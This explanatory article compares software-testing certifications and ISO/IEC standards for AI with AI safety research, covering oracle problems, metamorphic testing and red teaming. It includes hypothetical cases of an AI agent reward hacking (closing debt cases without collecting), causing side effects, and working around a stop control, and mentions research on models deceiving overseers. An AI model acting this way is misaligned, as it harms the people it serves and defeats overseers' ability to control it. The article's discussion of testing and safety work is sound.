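# How software testing certifications and standards are redefining AI safety testing

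## Software testers, standards bodies and AI safety researchers

Software testers find faults in software and judge its quality. They have had professional certificates since 1998 and a series of international standards since 2013. Since 2020, the bodies that issue them have extended both to artificial intelligence. The main certifier is the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which writes the syllabuses and exams for the Certified Tester scheme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish the standards.

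AI safety researchers also test AI, looking for ways advanced models could cause severe harm. They work mostly in AI companies, government institutes and small non-profits. Their field developed largely apart from software testing. The two groups now share some terms, such as "risk" and "red teaming", but often mean different things by them.

### What a software tester does

Suppose a bank wants a program to approve loans for anyone who earns at least £30,000 a year, but a programmer misreads "at least" and writes "more than". *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (Cerquozzi, Decoutere and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary for such cases that ISTQB's entry-level exam is based on. The programmer's slip is an error, and the wrong line of code is a defect. A failure occurs when someone earning exactly £30,000 applies and the program rejects them. The defect can remain in the code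 for years without causing a failure if nobody with that income applies.

A tester first tries to provoke the failure. In black-box testing, the tester works from the bank's rule and ignores the code. Trying every income would take too long, so the tester divides incomes into two groups, below £30,000 and £30,000 or more, and expects the program to treat all incomes within a group the same way. The tester then picks values at the boundary, where programmers are more likely to make mistakes. The program should refuse an applicant who earns £29,999 and approve one who earns £30,000, and the second test exposes the defect.

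Sensible tests can still miss defects. If the programmer had written "exactly £30,000", both tests would have passed, and the tester would have needed a third, at £30,001, to catch the mistake. Cerquozzi and colleagues teach seven testing principles, the first of which is that testing can show defects are present but cannot prove there are none.

All of these tests are verification, which means checking a system against its specified requirements. Validation means checking whether the system meets the needs of its users and other stakeholders in actual use. If the bank's rule counts only the last three payslips, the program will refuse seasonal workers who would have repaid their loans. The program passes verification because it follows the rule, but it fails validation because the rule is poor.

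A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a program's output is correct. For the loan program, the oracle is the bank's rule and some arithmetic. The bank also sets acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the program must meet to be good enough to use. Testers often write these in a fixed form: given an applicant on £30,000 with no debts, when the applicant applies, then the program approves the loan.

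Testers don't have time to test everything, so they use risk-based testing to decide what to test first. They estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, and in the quantitative version they multiply the two. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the program misdates its letters, which would cost £2,000, and a 2% chance that it ignores applicants' debts, which would cost £1 million. The risk levels are £200 and £20,000, so the tester checks the debts first. Cerquozzi and colleagues list consequences that range from dissatisfied users and lost revenue to damage to third parties and, in extreme cases, injury or death. They also accept that testing may stop when time or money runs out, provided the stakeholders have reviewed the remaining risk and agreed to go ahead. The method requires someone to estimate both likelihood and damage. A bank with decades of loan records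 can do that fairly well, but estimating the likelihood of a kind of harm that has never happened is close to guesswork.

If the bank replaces its rule with machine learning, its engineers train a model on 100,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and the model estimates the chance that a new applicant will repay. The tester can still feed in applications without looking inside the program, but no longer has an oracle. If the model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and has no debts, there is no written rule to check that answer against. The bank could lend the money anyway, but repayment takes years, and one default would not prove that the refusal had been right. ISO/IEC (2020) call this the test oracle problem in their technical report on testing AI, 29119-11, and rank it as the main challenge in testing such systems.

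The acceptance criteria change too. The bank might now require the model to sort at least 90% of a held-back set of old loans correctly, and approval rates for men and women with similar finances to differ by no more than three percentage points. A single wrong refusal now counts towards a rate instead of breaking the criterion by itself. If the model misses its target, the cause may lie in the loan records rather than in a faulty line of code. For example, the bank's staff may have turned away most applicants from one district, leaving the model few examples from there to learn from. Somebody also has to choose the thresholds and which groups to compare. If nobody thought to compare districts, the model can treat one of them badly and still meet every criterion.

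### ISTQB and its certificates

The certificates began in Britain. Graham (2011) recalls in *Part 2. A bit of history about ISTQB certification* that in the early 1990s most people in software thought testing was easy and anyone could do it. Graham, a testing consultant, joined the working groups that followed a 1997 meeting at an American testing conference. The Information Systems Examination Board of the British Computer Society supported their work, and the first candidates received their certificates in October 1998. One aim was to create a common vocabulary, since testers used many different terms for the same thing. Another, in Graham's words, was "removing the bottom layer of ignorance" about testing.

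Accounts of ISTQB's founding differ. ISTQB's *Who We Are* gives the date as 1998, which fits the date of the first British certificates. In 2001, Graham facilitated the meeting in Sollentuna, Sweden, that formed the international body. *About ISTQB*, a page from the Sri Lankan member board, SL-STB, places the founding in Edinburgh in November 2002. The first Foundation syllabus under ISTQB's name followed in 2005.

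ISTQB is a not-for-profit association of member boards, each representing a country or region. The boards meet in a General Assembly, which elects the executive committee and the working group chairs. Volunteers in those groups write the syllabuses and exam rules. According to ISTQB's *General inquiries*, a member board typically consists of testing professionals, consultants, trainers and academics, most of them volunteers. Each board accredits training companies in its territory and either runs the exams or authorises a provider to run them. Trainers and consultants therefore help govern a scheme that creates demand for training, although candidates have been free to sit the exam without a course since the first British certificates. According to Graham, this was a deliberate choice, made because some rival schemes looked too much like a source of profit for trainers.

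By May 2025, ISTQB had administered 1.5 million exams and issued more than 1.1 million certificates in over 130 countries. It lists more than 300 accredited training providers. In ISTQB's *A Global Milestone in Software Quality* (2025), its president, Klaudia Dussa-Zieger, referred to over one million certified testers. The number of people must be lower, because ISTQB counts certificates, and many specialist certificates require the Foundation certificate first.

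Two of the specialist certificates concern AI. CT-AI covers testing AI-based systems, and CT-GenAI covers using generative AI to test other software. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) v2.0*, the CT-AI exam has 40 questions and lasts 60 minutes, with 25% more time for non-native speakers of the exam's language. Candidates need 29 of 44 points to pass. ISTQB recommends an accredited course but allows self-study. The questions are multiple-choice, according to *ISTQB® Certified Tester*, a web page by the exam provider iSQI, which listed the exam at US$87.09 in May 2026. iSQI recommends that candidates have some basic experience in testing, development or data work, but says they need no prior experience of AI or programming. Testers have long disagreed about whether exams of this kind show any skill at testing. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (Geruslu, 2026) collects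 practitioners' endorsements and criticisms.

### How ISO and IEC make standards

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, with subcommittees for particular fields. SC 7 covers software and systems engineering, including the main series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC 29119. SC 42 covers AI and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The two subcommittees share a working group on testing AI. Stuart Reid, its convenor on the SC 7 side in late 2024, also co-wrote the 2023 edition of ISTQB's Foundation syllabus, so the standards and the certificates draw in part on the same people.

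ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure for making a standard in their Directives, Part 1. A new standard starts as a proposal, which two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve. At least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. These experts write a working draft, and ISO explains that they act independently, not as delegates of their countries. National bodies then comment on successive drafts until the committee's chair judges that there is consensus. The Directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require everyone to agree.

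All national bodies then vote over a 12-week period. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, it must hold another vote. A project lapses if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. Standards bodies generally review a published standard at least every five years, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, which adds that fast-changing fields such as AI will probably need more frequent revision.

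A committee that cannot or does not want to produce a full standard can publish a lesser type of document. Much of the work on AI testing has appeared in such documents, and the type of document determines what a company can do with it.

| Document | When a committee publishes it | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The members have reached consensus on the content | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
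| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or a draft standard has failed to pass | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members |
| Technical report | The committee wants to publish information, such as a survey or an account of the state of the art | No, and no recommendations either | Simple majority of participating members |

ISO issues technical specifications for immediate use and to gather comments, intending that they may later become full standards. Software testing now has documents of every type in the table. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 (2022), which covers the general concepts of testing, is a full International Standard in its second edition. The 2020 document on AI, 29119-11, is a technical report. Developers can learn from it, but it contains no requirements that a customer or regulator could use to check whether a company complies. ISO/IEC 42119-2 (2025), a technical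 specification that applies the 29119 series to AI systems, does contain requirements. Even a full standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### AI safety researchers and the idea of red teaming

Unlike software testing, AI safety research has no common syllabus and no exam that its practitioners are expected to pass. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, which test models before release. Several governments have set up institutes with technical staff, including the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Independent organisations also evaluate models. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who oversee them.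 These researchers want to know, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. BSI refers to some of this work in material on a planned standard for testing AI, citing the joint testing exercises that a network of government institutes held in November 2024 and February 2025.

Both groups claim red teaming as their method, but it is older than either. During the Cold War, American war-gamers used red for the Soviet side, and a red team played the enemy so that commanders could find weak points in their own plans. The idea spread to computer security. In the 1970s, "tiger teams" broke into American military computer systems, with permission, to show how poor the defences were. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency red team got into Defense Department networks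 using tools that anyone could have found on the internet.

Red teaming of language models came much later. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that might draw offensive replies from another, and researchers at Anthropic paid people to attack chatbots by hand. Both groups called the work red teaming, but success is harder to judge than in the older kind. A security red team usually knows when it has succeeded, because an intruder either gets into a network or does not. A chatbot gives some reply to almost anything, and a person or another program has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Testers therefore lack an oracle, as they did with the loan model, and people disagree far more about what the right answer would be.

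Software testers have now taken up red teaming. Version 2.0 of ISTQB's CT-AI syllabus, released in April 2026, includes it among the techniques for testing large language models. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on red teaming, 42119-7, with definitions, objectives and methods aligned with the 29119 series.

Certified testers learn to agree on criteria before a test, put the worst risks first and report which defects remain. AI developers could use these habits, but the habits work best on failures that somebody has anticipated and found a way to score. Some of the harms that worry safety researchers are hard to anticipate or score. It is unclear whether making AI testing a certified profession improves safety or narrows what counts as a harm.

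## How ISO/IEC standards define AI risk and testing

ISO and IEC treat an AI system as software with some properties that ordinary programs lack. In their view, testers can keep their existing discipline and add methods for those properties. ISO and IEC have taken this approach from *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), the technical report 29119-11, to *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), the technical specification 42119-2. ISTQB built its AI testing syllabus partly on the same foundations.

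### The case for treating AI as software

Much of an AI product is ordinary code. The bank's loan model, for example, sits between a web form that collects applications and a program that writes letters. If the form passes on monthly income where the model expects annual income, even an excellent model will reject nearly everyone. Testers have looked for faults like this for decades, but a researcher who studied only the model would miss them.

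The test process doesn't depend on whether engineers wrote a program's rules or trained a model. In both cases, somebody has to decide what to test, design and run the tests, record the results and report them to whoever decides on release. According to the 2025 ISO/IEC specification, the testing concepts of the 29119 series can apply to any AI system.

Even the test oracle problem is older than the current wave of AI. Scientists simulate the weather because they cannot work out the answer by hand, so they have no correct answer to compare the program's output with. In 1998, computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and his colleagues proposed a method for testing such programs, which is now also used to test AI.

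Common methods would also make results easier to compare. If two laboratories test the same chatbot and report failure rates of 2% and 20%, a buyer cannot tell which figure to trust unless both explain their methods in the same terms. The proposal for ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which is to become Part 8 of the 42119 series, describes current methods as fragmented and reports that companies, including model developers, increasingly want them standardised.

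This is a good argument for using the test process on AI, but a weaker argument that the process will find severe failures nobody has anticipated.

### Testing without an oracle

The 2020 report is an introduction for testers who are new to AI. The systems it covers can be complex, poorly specified and non-deterministic (the same input may produce different outputs). These properties make it hard to write acceptance criteria and to tell whether a test has passed.

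Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, a review by a consultancy for medical-device makers, disputes how serious the oracle problem is. It argues that a manufacturer who claimed not to know the correct output would have trouble with the body that approves its device. If a program looks for cancer in CT scans, the manufacturer must state for every test scan whether the program should find a tumour. Experts supply those answers when they label the scans.

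Labels solve much of the problem for a narrow task, although they can be wrong. ISO/IEC warn in a note to the 2025 specification's definition of "ground truth" that a label may not match the real world. Labels help less when a system can produce any text, because nobody can list every acceptable answer in advance.

The 2020 report covers five black-box methods:

- **Combinatorial testing** reduces the number of tests by choosing combinations of inputs. If a loan form has ten fields with three possible values each, there are 59,049 possible applications, but 15 well-chosen ones can include every pair of values.
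- **Back-to-back testing** compares the system with another version of it, perhaps one that a separate team built. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but both can agree on a wrong answer.
- **A/B testing** uses statistics to find out which of two versions performs better.
- **Metamorphic testing** checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input.
- **Exploratory testing** leaves testers free to invent tests as they go, guided by what they have just seen. ISO/IEC describe it as a hunt for hidden properties, which makes it the closest of the five to red teaming.

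Chen's method from 1998 was metamorphic testing. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, has no debts and wants to borrow £5,000. The bank's model puts the chance of repayment at 81%, and nobody knows whether that is right. The tester raises the applicant's income to £33,000, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. A higher income should not make repayment less likely, so if *f* is the model's estimate, *x* the original applicant and *x′* the richer one, the tester expects:

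*f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*)

Testers call this rule a metamorphic relation. If the second estimate is 76%, the model violates the relation, and the tester has found a probable defect without knowing the right answer for either applicant. A computer can repeat the check on 10,000 old applications and count the violations.

Another relation could catch the district bias described earlier. The tester changes only the applicant's address and expects the estimate to stay the same. Before writing this relation, someone must decide that the district should not affect the estimate, which is a judgement about fairness that no testing method can provide.

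*Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Towey, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls metamorphic testing a mainstream answer to the oracle problem and says it has revealed real bugs in many kinds of software. Researchers have used it to test Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and found conflicting results in the module that detects obstacles by camera.

A violation doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. Applicants who report unusually high incomes may be more likely to be lying, in which case the model's prediction reflects a pattern the tester missed. Passing also proves little by itself. Ministry of Testing's *Metamorphic testing*, a page on a website for testers, describes the purpose as checking that models behave consistently, but a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that gave every applicant an 81% chance of repayment would satisfy both relations and be useless.

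Tests of chatbots have the same strength and weakness. A tester might check that a chatbot that refuses to explain in English how to make a poison also refuses in Welsh. The test would expose a safeguard that works in only one language, but a chatbot that gave full instructions in both would pass.

### Neuron coverage

With white-box methods, testers examine the inside of a program. For ordinary code, they often measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. If the tests run 80 lines out of 100, they cannot reveal a failure caused by the other 20. Coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same few lines of arithmetic. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that the arithmetic uses.

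The 2020 report therefore includes coverage measures for neurons, the simple computing units that make up a network. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number and passes it on. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

If the loan model has 1,000 neurons and 200 test applications together activate 870 of them, coverage is 87%. The tester can then look for applications that activate the remaining 130.

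ISO/IEC list five further measures. Threshold coverage counts a neuron only if its output exceeds a chosen value. Sign change coverage requires each neuron to give both positive and negative outputs during the tests, and value change coverage requires each neuron's output to change by a chosen amount. Sign-sign coverage and layer coverage apply to combinations of neurons.

The Johner Institute points out a practical flaw in these measures. The report counts a neuron as active when its output is above zero, which works for one common type of neuron but not for the sigmoid, whose output is always above zero. In a network made only of sigmoid neurons, a single test would achieve 100% coverage.

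The deeper flaw is that neurons have no specification. A programmer can usually say what a line of code is for, so a tester who finds that no test has run it knows what remains unchecked. Few neurons have such a clear purpose, so a tester who learns that 130 of them stayed inactive knows very little about what the model might do when they switch on. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* notes that earlier studies had judged neuron coverage measures only where an oracle existed. The paper examined cases without one and found some of the measures useful for judging test sets, but not robust enough.

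The Johner Institute found the 2020 report superficial, thought its writers knew more about software engineering than machine learning, and told auditors not to treat it as the state of the art. The report suggests testing for bias with unbiased test data, which the institute calls almost tautologous. The institute publishes its own guidelines on the subject, so it is not neutral, but the example supports its criticism, because a tester who could recognise unbiased data would already have solved most of the problem.

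### Human values, side effects and reward hacking

Despite its faults, the 2020 report covers some of the same concerns as AI safety research. Clause 5.2 is "Aligning AI-based systems with human values", clause 5.3 is "Side-effects" and clause 5.4 is "Reward hacking".

Suppose the bank has an AI agent chase late payments and rewards it for every case it closes. If the agent marks cases as closed without collecting any money, it is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the job. If the bank rewards it for money recovered instead, the agent might call debtors at 3 a.m. Their lost sleep is a side effect, a harm the agent has no reason to avoid because the reward doesn't account for it. Alignment is the wider task of getting a system to pursue what people actually want.

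These ideas came from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists side effects and reward hacking among five practical research problems. It also lists distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, and the 2020 report defines that term too. Software testers thus put part of the safety researchers' agenda into an ISO/IEC document four years later.

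The report gives little room to clauses 5.2 to 5.4, which all fall on pages 23 and 24 along with a clause on ethical requirements. The free sample includes the headings of clauses 5.2 to 5.4 but not their text.

According to the contents list, ISO/IEC describe seven AI-specific characteristics, such as autonomy, bias and complexity, in clause 5.1 and return to all seven in clause 6.1 as challenges for testers. Human values, side effects and reward hacking have no matching headings in clause 6.1, so a tester could learn that reward hacking exists but find no section on how to test for it.

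### The quality model

Standards writers usually bring a new concern into testing by naming it as a quality characteristic, a property that people can specify and test in a product. ISO/IEC 25010 lists these characteristics for software in general, including reliability, security and usability. The 2020 report described this list as incomplete for AI because it lacked properties such as autonomy, bias, transparency and non-determinism, although Johner Institute doubted that they were really missing.

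ISO/IEC published 25059, an extended model for AI systems, in 2023. It mainly adds sub-characteristics, each of which belongs to a broader characteristic in the general model.

| Addition | Broader characteristic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | How accurately the system learns from data or its own earlier actions and uses this in later predictions |
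| Robustness | Reliability | How well the system keeps producing correct results in any circumstances |
| Transparency | Usability | How well suitable information about the system reaches the people concerned |
| User controllability | Usability | How well a user can intervene in the system's working in good time |
| Intervenability | Security | How well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm |
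| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Freedom from risk | How far the system reduces possible risks to society |

The arrangement affects later standards. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft on assessing neural networks, notes that the model places robustness under reliability, so robustness means maintaining performance as conditions vary.

At the bank, user controllability covers whether a user, such as a loan officer, can correct the model's decision before the letter goes out. Intervenability covers whether an operator, such as the engineer who runs the system, can halt all automated decisions when the model starts refusing everyone. A tester can check intervenability by using the stop control and timing how long the decisions take to stop.

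Safety researchers also consider whether a capable agent might work around the stop control because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. The timing test does not cover this case, although the definition of intervenability is broad enough to include it. Testing for it requires a situation in which the agent has a reason to resist, and a tester who thinks of the control as an ordinary feature is unlikely to create one.

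Societal and ethical risk mitigation is by far the widest addition, extending to fairness, privacy, accountability and human control of technology. It is difficult for testers to apply because no single test measures "risk to society". Someone must turn the phrase into a criterion, such as the bank's limit on the gap between men's and women's approval rates. Harms that are easy to count will tend to become criteria, and the rest may go untested.

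### From a risk to a test

The 2025 specification turns these definitions into a procedure by requiring testers of AI systems to follow the test processes in 29119-2 and the documentation rules in 29119-3. SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, prepared the 2020 report alone but wrote the 2025 specification jointly with SC 42, the AI subcommittee. National bodies voted on the final draft between 9 June and 4 August 2025, and ISO/IEC published the specification in November.

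The procedure starts with identifying risks. Testers can work from the system's functions, its technical components or checklists, and ISO/IEC suggest basing the checklists on the quality characteristics in 25010 and 25059. To organise the risks, ISO/IEC divide an AI system into six areas: development and operational processes, AI functions such as decisions, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs. The bank's testers might note under "data" that the loan records contain few applicants from one district.

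Next, the testers rank the risks by likelihood and severity, as in other risk-based testing. For likelihood, ISO/IEC mention the quality of the requirements, staff ability, system complexity and historical information, which is scarce for harms that have never happened.

The testers then choose how to treat each risk, and testing is only one option. An organisation may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan. ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can create or increase another. For instance, if the bank removes addresses from its data to prevent district bias, it will be harder to check whether the bias has gone.

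If the treatment is a test, the testers pick a test level, which is a stage of testing with its own object and aims. The usual sequence runs from units of code through integration and the whole system to acceptance. ISO/IEC add two levels for AI, which normally come after unit testing and before integration:

- **Data quality testing** examines the data that goes into the model. The bank's testers would check whether the loan records represent all the districts it serves.
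- **Model testing** examines the model by itself. The testers would compare its estimates for similar applicants in different districts.

ISO/IEC call it essential to monitor a model in use by repeating its original tests from time to time. This would reveal concept drift, a decline in performance as the input data changes. If the original tests missed a kind of failure, though, repeating them will not find it.

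Within each level, testers select test types, which usually focus on one quality characteristic each. Common types include functional, accessibility and compatibility testing, and special types cover data and models. Testers then choose techniques for designing individual tests and measures of how much the tests cover. Finally, they document their work, for example in a test plan that directs the testing and in status reports for the project manager.

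The procedure lets an auditor trace each risk to the tests that address it, but its requirements mostly concern the process. Testers must determine suitable treatments for the risks they have identified, yet the clause on identifying risks lists possible approaches without naming any harm that every tester must consider. A company could leave biological weapons off its list of risks, test everything else carefully and still have followed the procedure.

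The specification defines stakeholders broadly, as anyone whom a decision affects. This would include people in the neglected district and potential victims of a weapon. ISO/IEC write that testers "should" identify and document the relevant stakeholders, which makes this a recommendation. They use "shall" for requirements.

### Whether the new specification replaced the old report

The 2025 specification covers many of the same topics as the 2020 report, but ISO/IEC have not formally replaced the report. The specification is a first edition, and its foreword does not mention cancelling an earlier document. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the 2020 report as published, at the stage that marks the close of a periodic review. In August 2026, BSI's catalogue described it as current and under review. A tester can therefore use both documents, although only the specification contains requirements.

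Human values, side effects and reward hacking no longer have their own clauses. They do not appear in the headings of the new contents list, the 46 defined terms or the clause on identifying risks.

ISO sells the 34-page specification for 159 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends partway through the clause on test types. The rest includes a one-page annex on the characteristics of AI systems and a four-page annex with an example risk assessment, either of which could mention reward hacking. Both annexes are informative, meaning they explain and give examples but set no requirements. Even if they mention reward hacking, a tester can comply with the specification without testing for it.

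The newer document sets requirements, which a tester must be able to carry out and an auditor must be able to check. In 2020 there was little agreement on how to test whether a system shares human values, but a technical report could describe the problem without solving it. The change need not mean a loss of interest in alignment, but the document with more authority still contains less on the subject that matters most to many safety researchers.

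Some definitions improved, including that of bias. The 2020 report defines bias as the distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction", so a tester must decide what the fair prediction would be before measuring bias. The 2025 specification defines it as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. A tester can measure that difference directly and then consider whether it is fair.

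### Two meanings of risk

ISO has two main definitions of risk, and they can lead testers to different conclusions about the same failure. ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and the effect can be good or bad. A bank that launches a new kind of loan takes a risk in this sense even if the most likely surprise is a larger profit.

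ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for people who write safety standards for products such as toys and electrical appliances. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a faulty heater that might burn down a customer's house poses a risk even if the fire would cost the manufacturer nothing.

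Suppose a bank's loan model wrongly refuses 500 creditworthy people in one district. Under ISO 31000, the size of the risk depends on the bank's objectives. The risk is small if the bank cares only about profit and loses little business, but larger if it also aims to treat customers fairly. Under Guide 51, the risk doesn't depend on the bank's aims, but a refused loan may not count as harm because it injures nobody and damages no property.

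In the 2025 specification, ISO/IEC cite Guide 51 as the source of their definition but replace "harm" with "a negative event". The definition now again covers the refused loans, along with privacy breaches and false information. It also covers late delivery and lost revenue, which Guide 51 would exclude. It does not specify for whom the event must be negative, so someone planning tests for the bank will naturally think first of events that are negative for the bank.

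The specification refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, for guidance on managing AI risks. A tester who follows both documents starts with a definition of risk that resembles the one used in product safety, then uses a process designed around an organisation's objectives.

ISO 31000 allows an organisation to make public safety one of its objectives. A company that sincerely does so will rank a severe public harm high under both the ISO 31000 and product-safety definitions of risk. The definitions give different results when a harm falls mainly on outsiders and the company has not made their safety an objective. A product-safety definition then gives the tester a reason to record the risk regardless of the employer's priorities.

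### Red teaming and generative AI

ISO/IEC are extending the 42119 series to methods that AI safety researchers already use. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), is the furthest advanced of the new parts and had reached a late draft that year. It covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a given property, as well as simulation and evaluation.

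The planned scope of ISO/IEC's Part 7, *Red teaming*, covers identifying risks and ways of attacking a system, planning and carrying out an assessment, reporting the findings and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. It is meant to apply to every type of AI system, with methods that follow the 29119 test processes "as appropriate". The qualification matters because a planned test process usually starts from identified risks, while one purpose of red teaming is to find risks that nobody has identified. If the drafters interpret "as appropriate" loosely, red teams will remain free to follow a surprising result, but a strict interpretation could turn red teaming into another list of prepared tests.

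In August 2026, Part 7 was still an approved work item with no published text. Under ISO/IEC's 36-month limit, the committee has until about April 2028 to bring it to final approval, or a year longer with an extension. SGS, a large testing and certification company, was already offering AI testing "aligned with ISO/IEC 42119" in January 2026, according to its sales page *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). The service included red teaming, but only the overview in Part 2 had been published by then, so SGS had no finished ISO/IEC specification on red teaming to follow.

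Part 8 covers systems that generate text from text prompts, such as chatbots. Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, according to Indiplomacy (2026), at the start of an SC 42 meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 countries. By June, ISO/IEC reported that a working group had prepared a draft, although the project was still at its first formal stage.

The proposal lists risks that generative AI creates, such as made-up answers and the spread of toxic content and misinformation at scale, and risks that it makes worse, such as bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. It would combine red teaming with benchmarking, which scores a system against a target fixed in advance. The red teaming would cover only attacks through prompts, not methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

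The standard's drafters also intend to describe what a good assessment must achieve without setting figures such as a minimum number of prompts, because a fixed number would soon look arbitrary as models and attacks changed. But without such figures, the standard is less able to produce the comparable results they want. One company might try 200 prompts and another 200,000, and both could report meeting the same objective.

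The scope of Part 8 refers to "quality assessment (which encompasses safety)". This fits the approach of the whole series, and the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 likewise made safety one of nine quality characteristics of a software product. The approach helps companies that already test for quality, because they can add safety to work they know how to plan and pay for.

Quality usually involves trade-offs. A company may reasonably accept a slower chatbot for its own customers in return for more accurate answers. But Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a product that exceeds the tolerable level of risk is unsafe however good its other qualities are. An assessor of chatbots would need a similar limit for the worst outcomes, such as usable instructions for a weapon. If Part 8 sets no limit, the company that orders the assessment will have to choose one.

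## What ISTQB teaches a certified AI tester

A working tester is more likely to meet these ideas in a training course than in an ISO/IEC specification. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid et al., 2026) sets out what candidates must learn for version 2.0 of the CT-AI certificate. Its references include ISO/IEC 29119-11, 25059 and 42119-2.

ISTQB's CT-AI certification is meant to introduce the basic concepts of AI, especially machine learning, and show how to test systems that use AI. Candidates must already hold the Foundation certificate. ISTQB considers CT-AI suitable for testers, but also for project managers and IT directors who want a basic understanding.

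### Three days of training

An accredited course must include at least 19.5 hours of teaching, which ISTQB counts as three days. *Sample Exam set A* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) has 40 practice questions in the order of the syllabus. They show roughly how much each chapter counts, though official exams can differ.

| Chapter | Minutes | Share of teaching | Points in the sample exam (out of 44) |
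|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | 120 | 10% | 6 |
| Quality characteristics, including safety | 45 | 4% | 3 |
| Machine learning | 375 | 32% | 8 |
| Testing AI-based systems, including red teaming | 195 | 17% | 8 |
| Testing input data | 180 | 15% | 7 |
| Testing the model | 225 | 19% | 10 |
| Testing the development process | 30 | 3% | 2 |

The machine learning chapter takes almost a third of the course time. ISTQB considers this knowledge essential because failures often begin early, when engineers prepare the data or choose a model. Suppose the bank's engineers report that their loan model sorts 96% of old loans correctly. A tester who has trained a model will ask whether any of those loans were also in the training data, because a model can do well on examples it was trained on. Five of the course's eight hands-on exercises are in this chapter. Trainees prepare a dataset, train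 a model on it and measure the results.

The exam gives more weight to testing than the syllabus does, and machine learning accounts for less than a fifth of the points in the sample exam. Safety has a small place in both. It shares a 45-minute chapter of the syllabus with seven quality characteristics and acceptance criteria. ISTQB sets no times within a chapter, but an even split among this chapter's three learning objectives would give safety 15 minutes.

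The course was longer in version 1.0, when the *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021) required 25.1 hours. The release notes for version 2.0 attribute the major rewrite to how quickly AI had changed. More than half of the time saved comes from removing a chapter on using AI to test other software, which CT-GenAI now covers. Version 2.0 also reduced the material on performance metrics, dropped test environments and added generative AI. The chapter on quality characteristics shrank from 105 minutes to 45. A separate 150-minute chapter on testing those characteristics disappeared, although parts of it, such as bias and test oracles, moved elsewhere.

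ISTQB grades each learning objective by what the candidate must do: remember, understand, apply or analyse. Of the 43 objectives in version 2.0, 39 ask for understanding. The other four require candidates to apply a skill:

- calculating performance metrics
- red teaming
- checking a dataset against rules
- metamorphic testing

No objective in version 2.0 requires analysis, whereas at least two in version 1.0 did. Candidates had to select test objectives and acceptance criteria for a particular system, and to select test techniques for a particular system. These choices determine which harms a tester looks for. A tester with the new certificate has shown knowledge of more up-to-date methods, but less ability to choose between them.

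### Sorting risks by where they arise

Dussa-Zieger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to categorise the risks of machine learning. They suggest following the order in which engineers build a system and dividing the risks into three areas: input data, the model and development. They also mention sorting risks by the quality characteristics in ISO/IEC 25059, but organise three chapters around these areas.

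Each of these chapters opens with a table that pairs risks with tests. Here is one row from each, with an example from the bank.

| Area | Risk | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Inaccurate or inconsistent labels | Label correctness testing | Two clerks separately mark the same old loans as repaid or defaulted |
| Model | Harmful outputs, such as racist views or dangerous guidance | Red teaming | Testers try to make the bank's customer chatbot insult an applicant |
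| Development | Faulty division of data between training and testing | Data allocation review | A reviewer checks that no loan appears in both sets |

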